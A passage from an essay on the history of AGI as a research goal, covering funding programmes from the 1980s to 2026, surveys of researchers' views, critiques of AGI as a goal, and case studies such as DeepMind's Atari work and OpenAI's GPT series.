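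| Strategic Computing (United States, 1983–1993) | Just over $1 billion | A pilot's assistant, a battle-management system and a driverless military vehicle |
| Alvey (United Kingdom, 1983–1991) | £350 million recommended, two-thirds from government | Stronger British software, chips, interfaces and knowledge-based systems |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community, from 1983) | 1.5 billion ECU, half from the Community | Cooperation in information technology across Europe |
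| MCC (American companies, from 1982–83) | $50–100 million a year planned | Shared research on computers, including the Cyc project |

Most of this money was for computing broadly, including chips and software engineering. AI received part of it, and general AI received a smaller part.

The Fifth Generation project had the broadest stated aims of the government programmes. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted machines with judgement, but the project measured its progress in logical inferences per second. Computers of the early 1980s performed around 100,000, and the planners thought they could raise this a thousandfold by running many processors at once. They were in effect assuming that reasoning was logic and that machines only needed to do it faster. The project's largest machine had 512 processors, and ordinary commercial workstations soon overtook the project's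 hardware.

Leaders of the American programme disagreed openly over whether to pursue general or specific aims. Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing at DARPA, wanted to build up the underlying technology, including AI, and expected good applications to follow. Robert Cooper, his director, wanted to start with the applications and develop the technology they required. Cooper also knew that specific applications would persuade Congress. His version won, and the plan of October 1983 offered one project to each service: a pilot's assistant for the Air Force, battle management for the Navy, and an autonomous vehicle for the Army. Congress approved $50 million for the first year.

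Cyc was far more general than any of these, and a group of companies paid for it through MCC, a research consortium in Texas that the American computer industry used to compete with Japan. Its members included Digital Equipment, Motorola and later Microsoft. In 1984 MCC's head, the retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman, persuaded the Stanford professor Douglas Lenat to leave academia and give a computer common sense. Lenat planned to have people enter the everyday facts and rules of thumb that encyclopedias leave out because readers are assumed to know them. Once the program had enough of these, it would learn more by reading, and eventually it would run experiments and make new discoveries. He first thought a couple of million general statements would be enough, but later raised his estimate to about 200 million.

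Inman had to recruit Lenat to MCC, where Cyc ran for about ten years. Whatever Cyc achieved, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody would fund general aims after the failures of early AI.

### The second winter

In 1984, near the top of the boom, a panel at the main American AI conference discussed whether the field could avoid a dark age. Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster, and used the phrase "AI winter". Nilsson, who was running SRI's AI centre at the time, puts some of the blame on researchers, who had a motive to exaggerate. He thought colleagues in other departments mainly wanted him to "sprinkle a little AI" on their proposals to attract government sponsors.

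DARPA planned for Strategic Computing's vehicle to drive 20 kilometres at up to 10 kilometres an hour in 1985, but in that year's demonstration it covered one kilometre at an average of three kilometres an hour. It improved quickly, but shadows, dirt from tyres and low autumn sun still confused its vision system, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The Navy's planning software worked better, reproducing the judgement of fleet planners in hours instead of days. The Navy still dropped it when DARPA's money ran out, because it didn't need plans faster than its planners could produce them.

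Commercial expert systems applied rules taken from human specialists but contained no knowledge outside their speciality. MYCIN, a medical program, is said to have accepted McCarthy's description of a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test carried out during pregnancy.

Between 1987 and 1989 DARPA's budget for basic AI and Strategic Computing fell by about a third, from $47 million to $31 million. Several AI companies closed, and membership of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence fell from 16,421 in 1987 to below about 5,000 by 1996.

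Santilli's account of a retreat following the failure of general AI roughly fits what happened after Lighthill, at least in Britain, but it fits this winter badly. The products that disappointed customers in the late 1980s were specialised: rule-based advisers, fleet planners and a road-following vehicle. McCarthy and Lenat thought that narrow systems were the mistake and that AI needed more common sense, but most sponsors concluded that they should ask even less of AI. According to Nilsson, companies and agencies turned to databases, computer graphics, networks and data mining, and used AI as a component where it helped.

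### Public money for broader aims after 2000

DARPA returned to broader aims in 2003 with a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. Its managers wanted computers that could reason, learn from experience, take instructions, explain themselves and cope with surprises. They described it as the first broad research programme on such systems since Strategic Computing. The first awards were $22 million to SRI and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon. SRI's part, CALO, brought together more than thirty universities and companies.

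The return was only partial, because DARPA wanted general abilities in an assistant that would manage information and help military staff make decisions. It could therefore pay for broad research and still answer the question that sponsors used to ask Nilsson. He noticed a similar change in robotics at about this time, when laboratories began building household robots meant to do many different jobs.

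The Human Brain Project was larger. The European Commission chose it in 2013 as one of two research "flagships", with about €1 billion planned for each over ten years. The final total was €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted it as an AGI project, but the Commission presented it as a programme for neuroscience, medicine and computing. If it counts as public spending on AGI, it is probably the largest disclosed example.

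### Private money, 2010 to 2026

DeepMind had no such difficulty stating its aim, because its early backers were already interested in AGI or in its dangers. They included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Google bought the company in January 2014 for an undisclosed sum, which press reports put at anywhere from $400 million to about $650 million.

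Google then covered losses that few public agencies would have tolerated. According to its British accounts, DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a loan of £1.1 billion. The 2019 loss was about nine-tenths of the Human Brain Project's ten-year budget. DeepMind reported a profit in 2020, but its revenue came from other parts of the same group, so the profit reflects Google's internal prices more than a market for AGI.

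When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In a 2024 statement about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI said its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Donations therefore totalled roughly $135 million, compared with the $1 billion pledged.

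That was not enough for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI announced that the investment would support its work on building beneficial AGI. Few large companies, if any, had put so much money into work explicitly aimed at AGI. Microsoft also stood to benefit before AGI existed, because it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology. By 2025 it had committed a total of about $13 billion.

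ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made current products valuable in themselves, and spending rose steeply. According to CNBC, OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 but spent about $8 billion more in cash than it received. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Investors also gave large sums to new laboratories, some of which had nothing to sell.

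Most of the physical equipment belongs to larger firms. By their own accounts, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres. Early in 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. These companies used to pay for such investments from their profits, but they have begun to borrow. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet.

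### How much went to AGI in 2025

The latest full year, 2025, is the easier one to estimate. The estimate starts with organisations that state artificial general intelligence as their aim. OpenAI's revenue and cash shortfall together imply that it spent about $21 billion. Bloomberg reported that xAI used up $7.8 billion in the first nine months, which at the same pace would be $10.4 billion for the year. The two figures add up to about $31.5 billion.

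The figure is a lower bound on what AGI developers spend, because it omits every developer in China, as well as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division, whose costs their parent companies do not publish. It is not strictly a lower bound on what they spend on AGI, because much of OpenAI's spending goes on serving current ChatGPT users and on salespeople, offices and marketing.

At the other extreme, one could count the whole $410 billion of capital spending by the four big technology companies. That includes Amazon's warehouses, and data centres that run payroll software and store holiday photographs. Even the AI chips mostly serve products that people already use or that the companies hope to sell next year. But this total leaves out salaries and investment by smaller companies. Adding the two figures together would count some spending twice, because OpenAI's spending includes rent for computers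 that Microsoft's spending already covers.

Research spending is probably a better guide than either. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or $13.4 billion a year at that rate. If Google and Meta each spent the same on comparable research, and we count all of xAI's spending, the total is about $50 billion. The figures for Google and Meta are guesses, and either could be off by a factor of two.

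| Measure for 2025 | Amount | Multiple of the National Science Foundation's budget |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and xAI, all spending | About $31.5 billion | 3.5 |
| Research at four developers, rough estimate | About $50 billion | 5.5 |
| Four technology companies, all capital spending | About $410 billion | 45 |

The National Science Foundation, where Heilmeier wanted to send the speech research, has a budget of about $9 billion a year for nearly every science outside medicine. It reports spending more than $700 million a year on AI. The rough estimate for four private developers is about seventy times the foundation's AI spending.

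Whether the $50 billion counts as AGI funding depends, like the headcounts, on whether work on large language models counts as AGI research. Financial records can't settle this, because a training run would be recorded the same way whether or not it led to AGI. But a complaint in 2025 that AGI lacks money must be about which technical approach receives it, whereas the same complaint in 1975 could have been literally true.

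### Whether governments fund AGI

The very large sums that governments have announced for AI since 2025 are not public spending on AGI. In January 2025 Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI over four years. The money was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and other investors, and Congress appropriated none of it. The next month the European Commission said that it would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, most of which it expected from private companies. Neither announcement gave a public agency a budget for building AGI.

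In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission only advises Congress and cannot fund such a programme itself. A year later Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which is to build an AI platform to speed up scientific discovery. The order makes the work subject to whatever funds Congress provides.

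The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and national governments, is a better example of a government paying for AGI under that name. But we can infer little from a research institute about whether China spends on AGI at anything like the scale of the American companies. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, is sceptical that large language models will lead to AGI.

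In July 2025 the Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each directly to four AGI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The $800 million total is a ceiling, not the amount already spent, but it is far more than ARPA's $50 million for basic research up to 1975, even after inflation. Licklider's contracts let researchers decide what to work on, whereas these are for prototypes of AI agents that can carry out particular national security tasks.

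## What AI researchers say about AGI as a goal

By 2025, companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on research that could lead to AGI, but AI researchers didn't necessarily approve of the goal. The best-known evidence of their opinions comes from a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

### The AAAI survey

A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report about the future of AI research, which AAAI (2025) published in March. One of its 17 chapters is about AGI, and each chapter summarises answers to a survey of the wider AAAI community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

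Four of the results concern AGI as a goal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them from the AAAI report. In one, 77% of respondents chose designing AI systems with an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" over the "direct pursuit of ...", which 23% chose. In the other, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 70% opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms exist, and that 82% wanted any AGI developed by a private company to be under public control.

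The wording of the first question matters a great deal because its two options don't exclude each other. Respondents apparently had to choose one, since the figures add up to 100%. OpenAI's stated aim is safe AGI, so an engineer there could sincerely choose the acceptable balance of risk and benefit while working on AGI. That option is also hard to reject, since few people want AI with an unacceptable balance.

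Answers to another AAAI question show how much the alternative offered matters. Among respondents to the questions on machine reasoning, 47% called a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 41.6% called it valuable, so nearly nine in ten approved of a rather general aim when the question didn't set it against safety or mention AGI. The figures for reasoning in particular domains were similar, at 42.8% and 49.6%. However, human-level reasoning is only part of AGI, and these may not be the people who answered the AGI questions.

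The 23% figure is the share of researchers who ranked direct pursuit of AGI first when forced to choose, not the share who work on it. Somebody who designs software for reading X-rays may think the field should aim at AGI, and somebody who trains large language models may think safety comes first.

The 76% who doubted scaling were judging a method, and a researcher can think that larger versions of current systems won't reach AGI while still wanting it very much, as Yann LeCun does. Gizmodo reported the result as hundreds of researchers concluding that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. That fairly summarizes the doubts about scaling, but it could suggest that the respondents were keen to find the right way, when most of them had ranked something else above AGI.

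Respondents who opposed a halt didn't necessarily support AGI either. Some may have wanted AGI soon, while others may have thought it too distant to be dangerous. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. People in the second group might still have wanted AGI research to stop.

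### Who answered

The 23% probably represents a small number of people. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, which includes robotics. The AAAI chapter on ethics doesn't give the number of respondents, but its percentages (58.75%, 71.88% and 74.38%, for example) fit a total of 160. If 160 people also answered the question about priorities, 37 of them chose direct pursuit of AGI. If as many people answered it as chose the reasoning theme, about 60 did.

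People who volunteer to answer questions about AGI probably have stronger opinions about it, for or against, than their colleagues. The mix of employers could matter too. As a hypothetical example, if 15% of academics, 50% of corporate researchers and 20% of everyone else favoured pursuing AGI directly, the total with AAAI's mix of respondents would be 22%, close to the actual result. If half the sample came from companies and 40% from universities, the same opinions would produce a total of 33%.

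The real difference between universities and companies may be smaller than that. In their own, much larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% in universities and research organisations), which does not fit a simple split between believers in industry and sceptics in academia.

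### What has happened since

The AAAI answers predate most of the recent progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). AI models also outperform human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics.

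OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that is closer to the idea of general intelligence. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so the system has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said again that it had arrived. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

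Anyone who thought in early 2025 that the models of that time were close to their limits was mistaken. Someone who doubted scaling could still reply that developers have changed their methods as well as the size of their models, and that Astra's best score depended partly on the surrounding software. The 76% reflects opinion from about the start of 2025, and the same people would probably answer differently now.

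The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel that answers the same questions repeatedly. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely turn out to be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. That is a clear shift, though a modest one given what the models learned to do in the meantime.

### Whether, when and how fast

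Nobody seems to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that asks researchers whether they are trying to build AGI themselves. AAAI asked its respondents what percentage of their time they spent evaluating AI systems, and could have asked the same about AGI.

The largest relevant survey is by O'Donovan and colleagues, who emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About half (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI. These figures don't measure how many researchers wanted AGI, but those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of all respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

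The doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey are compatible with this belief that AGI is inevitable. If both results held for the same group of people, at least 27% of them would expect AGI but doubt that scaling current methods would produce it.

More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict AAAI's finding that 70% opposed a halt, because "slowing or stopping" combines a mild preference with a drastic one. A researcher could oppose a halt to AGI research and still want companies to release powerful models less often. Opinion may also have changed since the AAAI survey, but the two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

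Some of the people building these systems also want a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for US support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatures can't show what share of employees agree with the petition, because nobody counts those who read it and declined. But they show that people can lead work on very general AI and still be seriously worried about its risks, which is another reason not to treat AAAI's 77% as opponents of AGI research.

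Many other surveys collect forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI before 2100, and the panel's median forecast is 2050. These forecasts don't show whether the respondents want AGI or work on it.

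Surveys asking researchers when machines will match people are weak evidence about whether AGI is a respectable subject. In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues gave estimates, so the subject was no longer too embarrassing to discuss at all. But answering a questionnaire is much less risky than putting AGI in a grant application. Roughly 14% of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part, and those who found the questions silly may have been the least likely to answer. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected that asking for the probability of human extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

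The choice of sample has long been a problem. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups in 2012 and 2013, including people at an AGI conference and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they describe the AGI group as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. Polling such a group on whether AGI is a worthwhile goal would have revealed little, because its members were already committed to that goal.

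### Six objections to the goal

The most systematic argument against aiming at AGI is in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and 14 co-authors, including researchers at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, but don't claim that AGI created the traps.

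The first trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. An investor and a psychologist might both look forward to AGI, although the investor is thinking of a very profitable company and the psychologist of a machine that learns as a child does. The paper doesn't object to contested ideas as such, but it argues that researchers should discuss these disagreements openly because they reflect different values.

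The paper's next trap is "supercharging bad science". A vague goal leads to vague experiments, which are hard to fail. In one example, researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context. Unless they say what imagination is and which result would show that the model lacks it, nobody can prove them wrong. Researchers may also try many things, find something interesting, and then write it up as if they had set out to test for it. Presenting the work as progress towards AGI makes this harder to notice.

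Their third objection is that people present choices about values as if they were purely technical. "Intelligence" is partly a term of praise, like "health", so defining it means deciding which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise attempts to define a "universal intelligence", including one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for leaving such choices unexamined. A mathematical definition can be precise without giving anyone a reason to want a machine that satisfies it.

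In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. For example, researchers compete for the top score on popular benchmarks because it helps their careers, even when the score is a poor guide to how well a system works in practice. The paper's historical example is the neglect of deep learning for decades while the AI industry bet on expert systems. People who say that AGI was neglected make a similar complaint, that fashion can deprive a good idea of support, but they disagree with the paper about which idea was deprived.

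"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. A developer who promises a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for. A hospital can check a program for reading X-rays against the judgement of radiologists, but it is much less clear how to test a program sold as able to do anything. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and how well a system handles cases unlike those in its training. A system can improve in one of these without improving in the others.

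The last trap is exclusion. AGI is supposed to affect nearly everyone and replace experts in many fields, but few of these people help choose the goal. The cost of computing makes this worse, because even leading universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies. Journalists may then repeat a claim that AI can replace doctors, for example, without consulting any doctors.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, more variety in goals and methods, and a larger role for other disciplines and the people whom AI affects. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is an odd proposal given their discussion of vagueness, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. They reply that there are established ways to test whether a technology meets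 people's needs. That is true for a hearing aid or a search engine, but less obviously so for a whole field.

The weakest part of their case is the claim that pursuing AGI causes bad research. They give examples of bad research and of vague talk about AGI, but don't show that research aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research. One could test this by taking similar papers that do and don't state AGI as an aim, and comparing how often other researchers can reproduce their results. Until someone does, it remains plausible that the same pressures would produce the same bad papers even if researchers stated a different goal.

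### Harsher criticism

In MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Heaven argues that the idea can survive any disappointment. If AGI doesn't arrive on time, believers can change the date or the definition, and the promise of salvation or catastrophe remains as exciting as before.

The comparison to conspiracy theories fits prophecies about AGI better than it fits the research. Conspiracy theorists usually claim to have uncovered a secret plot, but OpenAI publishes its ambition on its website. Its models also pass or fail tests, and their scores have risen. Heaven's point about definitions is stronger, because neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI in a way that would let anyone show they were wrong.

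Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment. They note that definitions tend to suit whoever offers them, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has admitted to having no short definition. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse. They argue that reckless construction in the race to build AGI is the bigger threat, which makes sense only if a great deal of construction is under way.

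Some people oppose AGI research because they expect it to succeed. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported this as a call to suspend the development of AGI, but the sentence it quotes mentions only superintelligence, so someone could support the ban and still want machines that are as capable as people but no more.

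### What defenders of the goal can say

A shared goal can hold a field together. Researchers trying to build a general system have to ask whether work on vision, language, planning, robotics and much else would fit together, a question that specialists in one area have little reason to consider. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that many people adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single unifying vision, but they count this against AGI as a goal because they prefer many goals to one. They allow that a field may sometimes need to unite, as in a response to the climate crisis, but don't think researchers should assume that AI is such a case.

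A common goal makes it easier to combine results, but it can also lead everyone to try the same method. That risk depends largely on whether researchers are free to disagree about how to reach the goal, and AGI's supporters have always had very different designs in mind.

Defenders can also offer better definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss one proposal (Morris and others, 2023) that takes a practical approach, similar to the standard levels of driving automation, so that developers and regulators can discuss particular abilities and risks. They concede that it may avoid some of the traps, and they can't rule out further improvements. But they still worry that the words "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

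The other reply is that vague goals have served other sciences well enough. Biologists still disagree about what counts as life, but they have worked out how cells copy their DNA. Doctors don't need a final definition of health to treat malaria. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite a similar argument from work on privacy, that disagreement about the concept is useful because it lets privacy adapt to new technology and social conditions.

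But biologists made progress by asking narrower questions, such as how a particular enzyme works, and medical researchers test a drug against a particular disease. These examples support having a vague overall goal and precise goals for each piece of work. Vagueness does more harm when someone has to decide whether the goal has been reached, for instance because a contract depends on it.

### A taboo, an objection or a sign of success

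In AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell write that after the AI winters, the field learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many machine-learning researchers once avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". They say academics are still generally averse to such speculation, though a good number of leading researchers have recently gone against this. Their account supports the older complaints about respectability, but it describes a reluctance to make predictions, which is not quite the same as a reluctance to build AGI.

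Most of the published criticism doesn't look like a taboo, which would work through silence or ridicule. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give reasons, discuss the opposing view and admit what they can't rule out. AAAI gave AGI its own chapter, with contributions from Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook with Russell. Comparisons with conspiracy theories are closer to ridicule. A doctoral student who read Heaven's article might well leave the word AGI out of a job application, though there is no evidence of how often this happens.

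AGI is now prominent enough as a goal to draw criticism that would have been unnecessary in 1995, when Nils Nilsson urged the field to remember its original goal. Thirty years later, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted the field to stop treating AGI as its main goal, and suggested spreading computing power more evenly instead of investing most of it in AGI. Although AGI has become dominant, only a minority of the mostly academic researchers who answered the AAAI survey preferred it as a goal.

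## Whether the main advances came from teams aiming at general intelligence

The last step of the taboo argument is that avoiding general intelligence slowed AI down. This is true only if aiming at it would have produced advances that other research didn't. Eight well-known cases give a rough test. The first question for each case is whether the team, or the organisation it worked for, had publicly stated a general aim by the time it did the work. The second is whether the work, including what other people later did with it, made AI more general, so that one method or program could handle a wider range of tasks.

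### One learning method for many Atari games

DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, and their first famous program learned to play video games for the Atari 2600 console. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave it the screen image, the score and the possible joystick actions, but not the rules (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

A neural network took four recent frames as input and estimated, for each action, how many points the player could expect from then on. After a move, the program compared its estimate with a better-informed one: the points it had just won plus the estimated value of the best next move, slightly discounted because those points lay in the future. Suppose it had valued a move at 8, the move won 1 point, and the best next move was valued at 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training would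 raise the 8 a little. The program also stored its last million experiences and learned from random samples of them, because successive frames are so similar that learning from them in order can make training unstable.

Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for seven games, with one exception. The program normally acted on every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so they had it act on every third frame in that game. The program beat earlier learning programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

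The 2015 version did better than earlier methods on 43 of 49 games, and it achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It still failed at games that require long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge. In 2020 a later program succeeded at 57 games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

This case meets the first condition. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they wanted a single algorithm that could develop many abilities, which they called "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". In *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis imagined asking Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

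The result was general in a limited sense. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network that had mastered Breakout couldn't play Pong. But nobody had to design a new program for Pong, whereas Deep Blue would have needed a new program to play any game other than chess.

### What OpenAI was testing

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". An organisation with that aim can still work on narrow projects. That same month, OpenAI's strategy and communications director told a congressional committee that much of its research pushed AI forward "in specific areas", and gave the example of a system that played the video game Dota 2 (Clark, 2018).

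The GPT series of language models began two months later. The table gives the question OpenAI's researchers said they were testing with each of the first three models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

| Model | Parameters | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | Can one model learn from plain text and then, with a little extra training, do many different tasks? | Beat the previous best on 12 of 15 reported scores |
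| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Does a model learn tasks just by predicting text, with no extra training? | Partly; it was still poor at summarising and answering questions |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | Do larger models learn better from examples in the prompt? | Yes, on most tasks |

GPT-1 grew out of an earlier experiment, in which a model trained on unlabelled text was surprisingly good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. OpenAI wanted to know how far this would go. It trained GPT-1 on a few thousand books for a month, using eight graphics processors. In its announcement, OpenAI noted that better text prediction went with better results on other tasks, and concluded that more data and computing power should bring further improvement.

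Radford, Wu and colleagues complained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that existing systems were "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists". They speculated that GPT-2 would learn tasks on its own because the web is full of unintended examples of them. For instance, somebody writes that they hate the word "perfume" but that it sounds better in French, "parfum". A model that has to predict the last word will do better if it has learned some translation. On one test of reading comprehension, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

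In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 examples of a task in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test with no examples, 68% with one example and 71.2% with many. The researchers trained eight models of different sizes, and larger models tended to benefit more from examples. Some tasks remained hard, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

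OpenAI was deliberately testing for generality, at least in language, though it didn't know what it would find. Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1, recalls thinking of one task after another and saying, "I'm pretty sure it won't be able to do x". According to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), he would then quickly write a test and find that the model could more or less do it.

### Cyc, OpenCog, Soar and the Human Brain Project

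Other teams had equally general aims and much less effect. Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give computers common sense, eventually contained tens of millions of statements in a logical language. It divided them into contexts, so that "Dracula is a vampire" could be true in fiction without implying that vampires exist. Cyc could answer a question by chaining many statements together and show its reasoning. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers find patients who met complicated criteria. But people had to enter much of the knowledge for each new use, and Cyc never reached the stage Lenat had hoped for, when it would learn most things by reading.

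OpenCog stored knowledge as a large network of linked concepts. Several programs worked on this network at once, including one for uncertain reasoning and one that evolved small programs by trial and error. Ben Goertzel expected each program to help when another got stuck. Developers used OpenCog to control animated characters in virtual worlds and to produce some of the conversation of Sophia, a humanoid robot. These uses demonstrated separate abilities, but the combined system never became good at a wide range of tasks.

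John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982 to explore what general intelligence requires, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes Soar's main goal as building general AI agents with complex abilities. Soar represents a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of operators that change one state into another. Rules in its long-term memory propose operators. If the rules don't clearly favour one operator, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, solves it, and can save the solution as a new rule.

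Researchers have used Soar to fly simulated military aircraft and control robots. The architecture is general, but people had to write thousands of rules for the simulated pilots, and those rules did not help with medicine. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) describes Soar as still gradually evolving after more than thirty years. Soar may also have a delayed effect, because *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses its memories and decision loop to guide the design of agents built on language models.

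The Human Brain Project belongs in this comparison because the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted it as an AGI project. It produced detailed brain atlases, simulation software, an online platform for neuroscientists and computers with brain-like circuits. It didn't simulate a whole human brain, and its work had little visible influence on the AI systems that became more general in the same years. It would be unfair to call this a failure if the project's main purpose was neuroscience.

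### AlexNet and the transformer

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, at the University of Toronto. They entered it in a 2012 competition where each photograph had to be matched to one of 1,000 labels, including many breeds of dog. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

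Earlier programs mostly relied on features that experts had designed, such as descriptions of edges and textures. AlexNet learned its own features directly from the pixels of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its first layers learned to detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combined them into more complicated shapes. Very little of this is specific to dog breeds. With different examples, the same training procedure can produce a network that finds tumours or reads road signs. AlexNet also showed that ordinary graphics processors were fast enough to train a large network, so many other laboratories could try it.

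Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a team aiming at general intelligence, cited AlexNet as evidence that networks could learn better features than people could design. They also used AlexNet's code, and had to crop the Atari screen to a square because the code accepted only square images.

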